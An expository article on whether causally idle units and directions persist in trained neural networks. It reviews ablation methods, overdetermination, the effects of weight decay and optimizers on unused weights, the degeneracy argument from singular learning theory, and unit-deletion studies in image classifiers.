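# Whether causally idle units and directions persist in trained neural networks

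## What a causally idle unit or direction is, and how it is tested

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on example data. Some parts of the trained network may still be *causally idle*, meaning that removing or changing them has no effect on the output.

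Researchers usually look for such parts by *ablation*, which means replacing a part's activity with some other value and seeing what changes. The idea comes from neuroscience, where experimenters silence or destroy tissue and watch what the animal can still do. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that silencing one neuron at a time is hard in a brain but easy in an artificial network. In the image classifiers they review, most single neurons have little impact on accuracy. This finding is equally consistent with a network full of parts that do nothing and with one in which many parts do the same job, so that the others make up for the loss of any one.

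### Units, directions and the parts of a transformer

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. A *unit* is one coordinate of these activations, such as a neuron or, in an image network, a convolutional channel, which applies one small filter across the whole picture. Many networks use a nonlinear function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a ReLU unit's activation is often exactly zero. A layer's activations also form a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A *direction* is a vector of length one in that space, usually a weighted mix of many units. An experimenter can measure or overwrite the activations' component along a direction as easily as the activation of one neuron.

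Most of the later evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as having a *residual stream*, a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Every layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and writes to it by adding its result back in. Attention layers consist of several *heads*, which carry information from one token's stream to another's. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. An *MLP layer* handles each token separately. It expands the vector into neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and projects the result back down.

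The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating it along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A search for idle units alone would therefore miss idle directions in the stream.

### Four choices behind the word "idle"

A part $P$ of a network is causally idle if, for every input $x$ in some set $X$, the network's output $f_P(x)$ after an intervention on $P$ differs from its original output $f(x)$ by no more than some tolerance $\varepsilon$. Whether $P$ counts as idle therefore depends on the set of inputs, the intervention and the tolerance. It also depends on whether $P$ is one part or several removed together, because parts that are idle individually may not be idle together.

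Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define idleness relative to a set of inputs. Let $\psi$ be everything the network computes from some layer onward, and $X$ a set of activations at that layer. The *behavioural null space* is the set of changes $v$ for which $\psi(x+v)=\psi(x)$ at every $x$ in $X$. (The ordinary null space of a weight matrix $W$, the set of vectors with $Wv=0$, is stricter because it does not depend on inputs.) A change can lie in the behavioural null space for one set of contexts and outside it for a wider set. To show how tests can miss an effect that depends on context, they construct a small network in which the same change turns an example of class B into class A, as intended, when a number supplied by the context is below 0.75, but into a third class, C, when the number is higher.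 Testing only the low contexts would miss the switch to C, and ruling out such hidden effects would require testing every possible context, which Grant and colleagues concede is infeasible.

Whether a unit counts as idle depends just as much on how large an effect one tolerates. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units one at a time from a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. Removing unit 12 of the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and removing unit 6 lowered it by 1.4. Unit 6 is therefore idle under a tolerance of two points but not under a tolerance of one. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, objects more generally that researchers measure graded effects and then apply a somewhat arbitrary threshold to produce a yes-or-no list of causes.

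A coarse measure such as accuracy can hide the effect of removing a component. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, which scored 0.0% on a set of addition problems and 99.5% on a word-copying task. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so every head looks idle for addition. On the copying task, removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. The log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer still changed on both tasks when heads were removed, so it is the safer measure.

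### What can pass for idle

Several kinds of part can yield a null result. A unit may be *never active*, meaning it is zero on every input tried. A unit or direction may be *active but unread*, meaning it varies from input to input but the downstream weights cancel it or do not pass it on. A part may be *constant on real data yet able to matter*. It then carries no information about the input, but changing its value would change the output. A part may also be *duplicated elsewhere*, meaning it performs a real function that another part can also perform.

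Grant and colleagues give an example of a silent unit that can change a network's output when activated. In their toy classifier, one hidden ReLU unit is zero for every natural input. They took the average difference between the two classes' activations and added it to the activations of the two class-B examples, a common way of testing whether a direction encodes the class. The network switched its answer to A, and for one of the examples it did so entirely through the silent unit. A researcher who relied on this intervention alone would conclude that the unit helps the network recognise A, even though observation on natural inputs would show it doing nothing.

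### Ablation, patching and pruning

*Zero ablation* sets a part's activity to zero. *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over some dataset. *Resample ablation* replaces it with the value the part takes on another, randomly drawn input. Projects differ in which method they use, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) records, and each has a known weakness. Zero is an arbitrary value for the model, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), with no reason to expect it to be neutral. The mean can be a state that never occurs on any input. Mueller repeats an example in which the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, so their mean is the circle's centre. A resampled value is one that the part really takes, but it may conflict with what the rest of the model has computed about the current input.

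The kinds of idleness respond differently to these operations:

| Kind of part | Set to zero | Set to its mean | Forced to a value it never takes | Set to zero along with other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never active | No change | No change | Output may change | Adds no further change |
| Active but unread | No change | No change | No change | Adds no further change |
| Constant (not zero), yet able to matter | Output may change | No change | Output may change | Output may change |
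| Duplicated elsewhere | Often no change | Output may change | Output may change | Output changes once every copy is gone |

*Activation patching* is more selective because it picks out components that handle the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's activation with the saved value, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. A component that detects English sentences has much the same activation in both runs, so replacing it has almost no effect, even if the model relies on the component heavily.

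*Pruning* permanently removes weights, units, heads or layers from a network, usually to reduce the computation it needs. Engineers often retrain the network afterwards, so its continued performance is weaker evidence that the removed parts did nothing. Meyes and colleagues deleted a quarter of the filters in each of two important layers of VGG-19, a large image classifier. One pass of retraining brought accuracy back to within a percentage point of the original. After repeated rounds had removed about 80% of a layer's filters, the retrained network was still within four points. The deleted filters had mattered a good deal, but the rest of the network learned to compensate for their loss.

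Implementation mistakes can also produce spurious results. An attention layer joins its heads' outputs into one vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, which mixes them. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice *after* the mixing, when the slice no longer belongs to any one head. Across all 144 heads, the effects this code measured were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

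### How much the choice of method matters

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. *Deletion* removes information the part carried. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, because the replacement value makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts later layers in a state that never occurred in training. Only damage from deletion indicates whether the part was doing anything useful. To isolate it, they propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces the part with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the intact model's. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it draws from, and the best constant does no more than that average.

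Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median attention head or MLP layer, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Zero ablation thus showed about nine times as much damage as the missing information alone explains. The methods also ranked components differently. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each component's values with those from a matched prompt with other names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

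So a part that carries no useful information can look important under zero ablation. The opposite error is less of a worry with a single part, because if setting it to zero doesn't hurt performance, setting it to the best constant won't either.

The ranking of the methods varies between studies. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, a language model. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60.05% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51.3% when they set each ablated neuron to its most common value, 49.7% with its mean, 48.0% with zero, and between 17.9% and 27.0% with values resampled from random or machine-generated text. Resampling did better than zero in Li and Janson's comparison but far worse in the Mistral experiment, probably because Li and Janson drew their values from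 similar prompts and altered one component at a time.

The choice between zeros and means may hardly matter for parts with very large effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that knocking out five key heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on a set of school mathematics problems by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference well within the spread between runs. The choice can matter more when testing whether a part is idle, because the part's whole effect may be smaller than the gap between two methods.

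### Why two null results do not add up

Suppose a network's output is $\max(u_1, u_2)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are two units that are never negative and always equal. Say both are 2 on one input and 6 on another. Setting either one to zero leaves the outputs at 2 and 6. Each unit is therefore idle on every input, at zero tolerance, when tested singly. But setting both to zero makes the output 0 on every input.

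The result in this example also depends on the intervention. The mean of $u_1$ over the two inputs is 4, and setting $u_1$ to 4 changes the first output from 2 to 4, so mean ablation detects a dependence that zero ablation misses.

Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination. For example, two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Mueller argues that tests of single components will systematically miss such causes. Backup heads, which take over only once another head is gone, pose a similar problem. Heimersheim and Nanda treat the same structure as an OR gate and offer a partial remedy, which is to patch in the opposite direction. If we start from a run in which both units are 0 and restore only $u_1$ to 6, the output returns to 6, which shows the unit's influence. With an AND gate, restoring one input has no effect, while breaking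 either one destroys the output, so a careful experimenter patches in both directions.

We are less certain how often real networks contain anything as clean as the max example. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several components usually add, so each has a measurable share. Milder versions occur even in tiny networks. When Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from their digit classifier, removing some pairs did more damage than the two single removals combined. For one pair, the network still recognised more than half of the sixes when either unit was removed, but got them wrong when both were.

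A strict criterion would therefore call a unit idle only if it adds nothing to *any* subset of the other units. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) scores neurons by their average contribution over all such subsets, so a neuron that never contributes scores zero. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) proves that a unit with zero activation meets this criterion if ablating a unit means setting it to zero. The twins in the max example fail it, since each affects the output when the other is absent. Testing every subset is usually infeasible. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs but about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. In practice, nearly every claim that a part is idle is based on removing single parts or a few chosen groups, or on an argument from the weights.

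### The question about training

Once the four choices are fixed, we can ask what training does to idle parts. It might remove them, by giving them a use or by shrinking their weights to nothing. It might leave them as they were at the start. Or it might create them, if a part that affected the output early in training later stops affecting it. The answer can differ between kinds of idle part, and some idle directions do not depend on training, because a matrix that outputs fewer numbers than it takes in has a null space whatever its weights.

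In the digit classifier, unit 6 was one of four units, out of twenty in its layer, whose removal barely affected the network's performance. At the end of training, the incoming weights of all four had not changed significantly from their random starting distribution. Meyes and colleagues trained twenty more such networks and found that, across 400 units, removing a unit tended to harm performance less when its weights had changed less.

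## What training does to a part that has no effect

Networks learn by *gradient descent*. The *loss* measures the network's error on the training examples, and the gradient for a given weight is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. At each step, the algorithm moves every weight against its gradient by a small amount that depends on the *learning rate* $\eta$. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

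A weight that does not affect the loss on any example has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent does not change it. But a part of a network usually has several weights, and some may affect the loss even when others do not.

### The gradients of one neuron

Take a neuron that contributes $a\cdot\mathrm{relu}(w\cdot x+b)$ to the network's output $y$. Here $x$ is the vector of inputs to the neuron, $w$ holds its incoming weights, $b$ is its bias and $a$ is its outgoing weight. Write $z=w\cdot x+b$, and let $g=\partial L/\partial y$ be the rate at which the loss on one example changes with the output. The chain rule gives

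$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=g\,\mathrm{relu}(z),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=g\,a\,\mathbf{1}[z>0]\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=g\,a\,\mathbf{1}[z>0],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z>0]$ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Training uses the average of these over many examples.

Suppose the neuron is dead, with $z\le 0$ on every training input. Then all three gradients are zero on every example, whatever the value of $a$. The neuron stays exactly as it is, even if it would be useful once active. It can still come back to life in a deeper layer, because $x$ then consists of the activations of earlier layers, which go on learning and may carry $z$ above zero. (How neurons die in the first place, including the deaths that the Muon optimizer causes, is a matter for a later section.)

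Now suppose the neuron is active on some inputs but $a=0$, so it has no effect on the output. The gradients on $w$ and $b$ are zero because they contain the factor $a$. The gradient on $a$ is the average of $g\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$, which is zero only if the products cancel across examples. If $\mathrm{relu}(z)=2$ and $g=-0.5$ on a batch of one example, the gradient is $-1$, and a learning rate of 0.01 moves $a$ from 0 to 0.01. The neuron then affects the output, and $w$ and $b$ get gradients too. This happens only while there is error left to reduce. In a network that already fits its training data, $g$ is close to zero on every example, so the neuron can stay idle.

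If a neuron's incoming weights $w$ and bias $b$ are exactly zero, as well as its outgoing weights $a$, every gradient vanishes again, and SGD cannot move them, whatever the learning rate or batch. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) calls this an *invariant set*. Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights likewise stay identical.

The last case concerns only part of a neuron's weights. The gradient on $w$ is a sum of multiples of the inputs. So if some direction $u$ satisfies $u\cdot x=0$ for every training input, the component of $w$ along $u$ gets no gradient and keeps its random initial value. In the standard set of handwritten digits, for instance, the corner pixels are always black, and the weights from those pixels never learn anything. (This is a fact about the data. Some layers also ignore certain directions because of their shape, which comes up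 later.)

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) examines these leftover weights in networks where only the first layer is trained and the data occupy only some of the input dimensions. The weights are causally idle on the training distribution, but they make the output sensitive to changes perpendicular to the data. When the unused dimensions greatly outnumber the hidden neurons, a perturbation much smaller than the input can flip the classification, and the same direction works for every input.

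In these cases, the loss gradient brings an active but unread neuron into use and leaves dead neurons and unused weight components unchanged. It does not remove any of them for having no effect.

### What weight decay adds

Weight decay does act on idle weights. Language models are usually trained with AdamW, a variant of the optimizer Adam that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so that weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable pace. AdamW then shrinks the weight separately:

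$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}-\eta\lambda\theta.$$

Here $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of its square, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical $\lambda$ for language models.

If a weight has no loss gradient, only weight decay changes it, and each step multiplies the weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient. With $\eta=3\times10^{-4}$ and $\lambda=0.1$, that factor is 0.99997. The weight halves in $\ln 2/0.00003\approx 23{,}100$ steps, and after 100,000 steps it keeps $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, of its original size.

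In practice the learning rate usually falls during training, and the decay weakens with it. An idle weight keeps a fraction $\exp(-\lambda\sum_t\eta_t)$ of its size. If the learning rate falls linearly from $3\times10^{-4}$ to zero over the 100,000 steps, the sum is half what it would be at a constant rate, and the weight keeps about 22% of its size. Most of the shrinkage happens early, so decay has little effect on weights that become idle late in training. A weight that becomes idle with 10,000 steps to go loses only about 1.5% of its size.

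An older method adds a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which adds $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient. Under plain SGD, this *L2 penalty* is equivalent to weight decay after rescaling $\lambda$ by the learning rate. Melamed and colleagues' leftover weights, for example, shrink by the same factor $1-\eta\lambda$ per step. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that the equivalence fails for Adam, which divides the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ along with the rest of the gradient.

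Under Adam with an L2 penalty, the penalty supplies an idle weight's only gradient, so $\hat m\approx\lambda\theta$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}\approx\lambda|\theta|$. In their ratio $\lambda$ cancels, leaving about $\pm1$, so the weight moves towards zero by nearly the whole learning rate at each step, however weak the penalty. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight of 0.02 would be near zero in roughly 70 steps ($0.02/0.0003\approx67$). The steps shrink somewhat towards the end, because $\hat v$ still contains the larger gradients from the start, but the decline takes on the order of a hundred steps, whereas AdamW needs 23,100 just to halve the weight. A weight that affected the loss until recently shrinks more slowly at first, because its old loss gradients keep $\hat v$ large for a while.

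Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so its step, unlike plain gradient descent's, is not a sum of multiples of the inputs. A weight component along an unused direction that mixes many pixels can therefore drift, though the weights from an always-black pixel still get no loss gradient.

Decay sometimes revives a dead neuron instead of removing it. This can happen when biases are exempt from decay, as they are in many training set-ups. Suppose a dead neuron has $b=0.1$, and the input that comes closest to activating it has $w\cdot x=-0.5$, so that $z=-0.4$. Once decay has shrunk $w$ below a fifth of its original size, $w\cdot x$ rises above $-0.1$, $z$ turns positive and the neuron gets gradients again. At the constant learning rate above, this takes about 53,600 steps. Under the falling schedule, it doesn't happen within 100,000 steps, because $w$ never falls below 22% of its original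 size. A neuron with a negative bias stays dead, since $z$ approaches $b$ as the weights shrink. If decay applies to the bias as well, $z$ shrinks in proportion and never changes sign.

### Inactive filters in image networks

The arithmetic predicts that an L2 penalty inside Adam should empty far more units than decoupled decay does. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran the comparison on a network with seven convolutional layers and 1,856 filters. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and counted a filter as inactive if its activation never exceeded $10^{-12}$ on any training image. The rows with regularisation all use $\lambda=10^{-4}$:

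| Training method | CIFAR-10: inactive filters | CIFAR-10: test error | CIFAR-100: inactive filters | CIFAR-100: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, no regularisation | 0% | 11.3% | 0% | 40.1% |
| SGD, L2 penalty | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 37.4% |
| Adam, no regularisation | 3% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Adam, decoupled decay | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |
| Adam, L2 penalty | 71% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |

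Filters rarely became inactive without regularisation. With regularisation, Adam produced many inactive filters, and more under the L2 penalty, as expected from the arithmetic. Mehta and colleagues also identified inactive filters by the size of a learned scale factor, which gave nearly the same counts. Deleting the filters identified this way did not change the test error of either regularised Adam network.

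But the speed at which idle weights vanish can't fully explain the gap between 40% and 71%. In this experiment, decoupled decay multiplied each weight by $1-\lambda$ per step, without the factor $\eta$. An idle weight would have halved in about 6,900 steps, and training ran for more than 300,000. That was long enough for either method to erase a filter that was idle throughout, so the gap probably comes from filters that were active for at least part of training.

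Mehta and colleagues explain how filters that respond to only a few images can disappear. Such a filter gets loss gradients only when those images come up, but decay shrinks it at every step. If the filter is used rarely enough, decay outweighs the gradients and the filter disappears. Adam with an L2 penalty worsens the imbalance because the penalty grows stronger as $\hat v$ shrinks between the filter's uses. In a simulation of a single weight with tiny random gradients, the L2 penalty inside Adam shrank the weight faster than either decoupled decay or SGD with an L2 penalty, even at smaller values of $\lambda$.

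Several variations support this account. AMSGrad, a version of Adam with a longer memory for past gradients, left 20% of filters inactive on CIFAR-100, compared with 47% for Adam, and had a slightly lower test error. Increasing the batch size from 20 images to 160, which gives a rarely active filter more frequent gradients, reduced the inactive share from 57% to 29%. Replacing ReLU with a function that passes a small gradient even when the neuron is off made less difference (41% instead of 47%), so the missing gradient of a dead ReLU explains only a little of the effect. Why Adam learns more selective filters than SGD is unexplained. *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), a later summary by the same three researchers, treats this as a secondary hypothesis that needs further study.

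Regularisation can create idle units by shrinking the weights of parts that had a small or infrequent use. The size of the effect depends heavily on the network's spare capacity. On CIFAR-10, 70% of filters were inactive in the full-width network, compared with 51% in a network with roughly half as many filters and 23% in one with roughly a quarter as many. When Mehta and colleagues trained the full-width network on ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection of photographs, at most 0.2% of filters were inactive. The 71% figure shouldn't be carried over to current language models, which mostly use decoupled decay.

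### Does training economise?

Intuitively, a trained network should have few idle parts. Gradient descent adjusts every weight, and a spare neuron could nearly always lower the loss a little, so training should put it to use. If it doesn't, weight decay should shrink the neuron's weights toward zero.

This argument is strongest for a neuron whose output no later layer uses, because a single training step is enough to start recruiting it. The ImageNet result is also consistent with the argument, since a hard task leaves little spare capacity. But that count includes only filters that never activate, so it would have missed an active filter with no effect on the output.

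The argument fails for a dead neuron, which gets no gradient. A part that matters only on rare inputs gets so little gradient that training may end before the part has changed much. The four nearly idle units in Meyes and colleagues' digit classifier are clear examples. Training had hardly changed their weights, and had neither put the units to use nor removed them.

Economising on weights also does not reduce the number of units. When decay drives all of a neuron's weights to zero, the neuron remains in the architecture, in the invariant set that Chen and colleagues describe, where no gradient can bring it back into use. Mehta and colleagues' networks were economical in that they used less than a third of their filters, but an interpreter who counts units would find them mostly idle.

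The randomness of SGD economises too, by a less obvious route. Imagine a weight near zero that changes at each step by a random *percentage*. A rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves it at 75% of its original size, so proportional noise shrinks the weight even though the average change is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a single weight $\theta$ with an invariant set at zero, the weight is drawn towards zero when

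$$\mathcal L''(0)+\tfrac12 D''(0)>0,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the training loss and $D$ measures the strength of the gradient noise, which grows with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. A negative $\mathcal L''(0)$ means that the loss would fall if the weight grew. Strong enough noise outweighs this and pulls the weight to zero anyway. In trained networks, Chen and colleagues found neurons that had vanished and neurons that had become copies of one another.

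However, this noise does not change a part that is already idle, because it comes from differences between the loss gradients of individual examples, and an idle part has a gradient of zero on all of them. Like weight decay in Mehta and colleagues' experiments, the noise turns parts that had some effect into idle ones.

### The argument from degeneracy

A solution is *degenerate* if many nearby parameter settings give the same loss. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use *singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, to argue that networks are biased towards degenerate solutions. They argue that this obstructs interpretability because many of a network's parameters take no part in its computation.

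The argument is about volume. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the region of parameter space around a solution where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ (unrelated to the decay strength) is the *local learning coefficient*, and the multiplicity $m$ affects only the logarithm. Suppose that $N_{\text{free}}$ of the $N$ parameters have no effect on the loss and that the loss rises quadratically in each of the others. The low-loss region is then a ball of radius proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the $N-N_{\text{free}}$ dimensions that affect the loss, and it is unconstrained in the rest. Its volume scales as $\varepsilon^{(N-N_{\text{free}})/2}$, so $\lambda=\frac12(N-N_{\text{free}})$.

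Suppose one solution uses ten parameters and another uses eight, leaving two free. Each time $\varepsilon$ falls by a factor of 100, the region around the first shrinks by a factor of $10^{10}$ and the region around the second by $10^{8}$, so the ratio of the second region's volume to the first's rises by a factor of 100. A dead ReLU neuron with $d$ inputs has $d+2$ free parameters, because small changes to its incoming weights and bias leave it dead and its outgoing weight can take any value. An unused direction in a layer's activations adds one free parameter for each neuron in the next layer.

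A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings and reweights them by how well each explains the data. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it is a theorem that the share of such a learner's probability near the most degenerate of the optimal solutions grows with the amount of data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the same reasoning to grokking, the late switch from memorising to generalising that some networks show.

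The theory predicts idle units only indirectly, because it counts directions in *parameter* space, and these can be free while every unit is in use. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change what the network computes. In an attention head, two of the weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so many pairs of matrices give the same head. Bushnaq and colleagues also show that neurons active on exactly the same inputs provide free directions, even if all of the neurons are useful. A low $\lambda$ is therefore compatible with dead neurons but isn't evidence for them.

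The tolerance matters here as much as it did in the definition of idleness. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a single parameter $w$ with loss $c^2w^2+w^4$, where $c$ is very small. At a coarse tolerance the quartic term dominates and $\lambda=\frac14$. At a fine enough tolerance the quadratic term dominates and $\lambda=\frac12$. They recommend measuring $\lambda$ at a chosen tolerance because real networks never train to an exact minimum. They also recommend using the change in the network's outputs instead of the training loss, because otherwise two different functions with the same average loss would count as one.

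A more serious doubt is whether SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner at all. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) concedes that there is little reason in advance to expect local search to prefer degenerate solutions, but derives a mechanism by which it might. Larsson studies gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction. For example, the loss $x_1^4x_2^2$ is zero along both axes. It rises quadratically away from the $x_1$-axis ($\lambda=\frac12$) but only as the fourth power away from the $x_2$-axis ($\lambda=\frac14$), so the valley along the $x_2$-axis is wider. A heuristic calculation indicates that a process starting on the $x_1$-axis drifts to the crossing point, switches to the wider valley and never returns. Larsson's general result describes the same effect for a broad class of losses, and it still holds with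 weight decay, which adds a drift towards smaller weights.

Larsson notes that the result does not cover ReLU networks, whose loss is not smooth enough, and does not prove that the noisy process converges to the limit it describes. We also think the assumption of equal noise in every direction is significant for idle parts. Such noise perturbs an idle weight as strongly as any other and lets it drift through the free region, whereas SGD's own noise leaves it where it is. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model SGD directly and conclude that it settles into something like the Bayesian distribution, adjusted for which solutions it can reach.

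Weight decay does not settle which of the two arguments is right. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, if some weights don't affect the output on the training data, decay pushes them towards zero. The free directions remain, and decay only selects the point along them where the weights are small. A network with small leftover weights responds little to kinds of variation that were absent from its training data. Consistent with this, Melamed and colleagues found that adding an L2 penalty made their networks harder to fool with perturbations perpendicular to the data.

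Measurements on language models bear on both arguments. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (*Compressibility Measures Complexity*, 2025) studied Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's weights to fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. The number of values a model needed to stay within that limit grew linearly with its estimated learning coefficient over a large part of training ($R^2=0.98$, with some checkpoints left out of the fit). Both quantities rose during training, so the models became less degenerate and harder to compress.

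This is what one would expect from the economy argument, since training was putting more of the parameters' precision to use. It does not refute the degeneracy argument, which is about the choice between solutions of similar loss, because the loss of these models was still falling. It does rule out the simple view that slack steadily accumulates during training. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are sensitive to their settings and probably differ from the true values. The estimates also describe a whole network with one number, so they do not show whether the remaining slack is in dead neurons, in unused directions or in parameters that are in use but can trade off against one another.

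## Wide networks and their removable and repeated units

One way to give a network more units than it needs is to widen it by multiplying the number of units in every layer by some factor. A wider network trained on the same data usually has the same or better test accuracy. The additional units may be idle, repeat what other units do, or do something new. Researchers have mostly tried to find out which by deleting units at random.

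### Random deletion and memorisation

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured how accuracy fell as they set units to zero one after another, in random order, in three kinds of image classifier. These were a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. Some networks had learned from correct labels and others from partly or completely shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising individual images. The networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner as units were removed.

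Morcos and colleagues explain this by capacity. Thousands of arbitrary labels take more information to store than a general rule does, so a memorising network should use more of its units, and a random deletion is more likely to hit one in use. The difference also appeared when they trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with unshuffled labels, varying only the starting weights, data order and learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood deletion better than the five that generalised worst.

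A network can also withstand the deletion of units because it holds copies of the same information. *Dropout* is a training method that switches off a random fraction of the units at each step. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a memorising network could withstand dropout by storing just enough copies of its information to survive the loss of that fraction. They trained digit networks with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%. The networks trained on shuffled labels lost little accuracy until the fraction of units deleted exceeded the fraction dropped in training, and then lost it quickly. A network can therefore survive the loss of a fifth of its units even if all of them store information it uses.

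(In the CIFAR-10 networks, setting units to their means did more damage than setting them to zero, the reverse of what Li and Janson found in GPT-2 small. A likely reason is that a ReLU unit is often at zero anyway.)

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether the units that are easiest to describe are the important ones. They scored each unit's *class selectivity* as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

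where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activity on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activity on all the other classes. A score of 1 means the unit is active for one class only. Selectivity hardly predicted how much the loss rose when they deleted the unit. The rank correlation was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship. In a plain-language account, Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, concluded that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with confusing responses.

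### Units that matter for a few classes

This conclusion depends on averaging over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the single-unit deletions on AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Deleting one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a 23-point loss on one lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so it is barely visible in overall accuracy.

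The bed unit was not unusual. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points. A unit's selectivity predicted its largest single-class drop, but the relationship may be loose. Barrett and colleagues describe the correlation as significant but relatively weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22, and report that many highly selective units were unimportant even for individual classes. They found that the summed size of a unit's weights is one of the better predictors of its importance.

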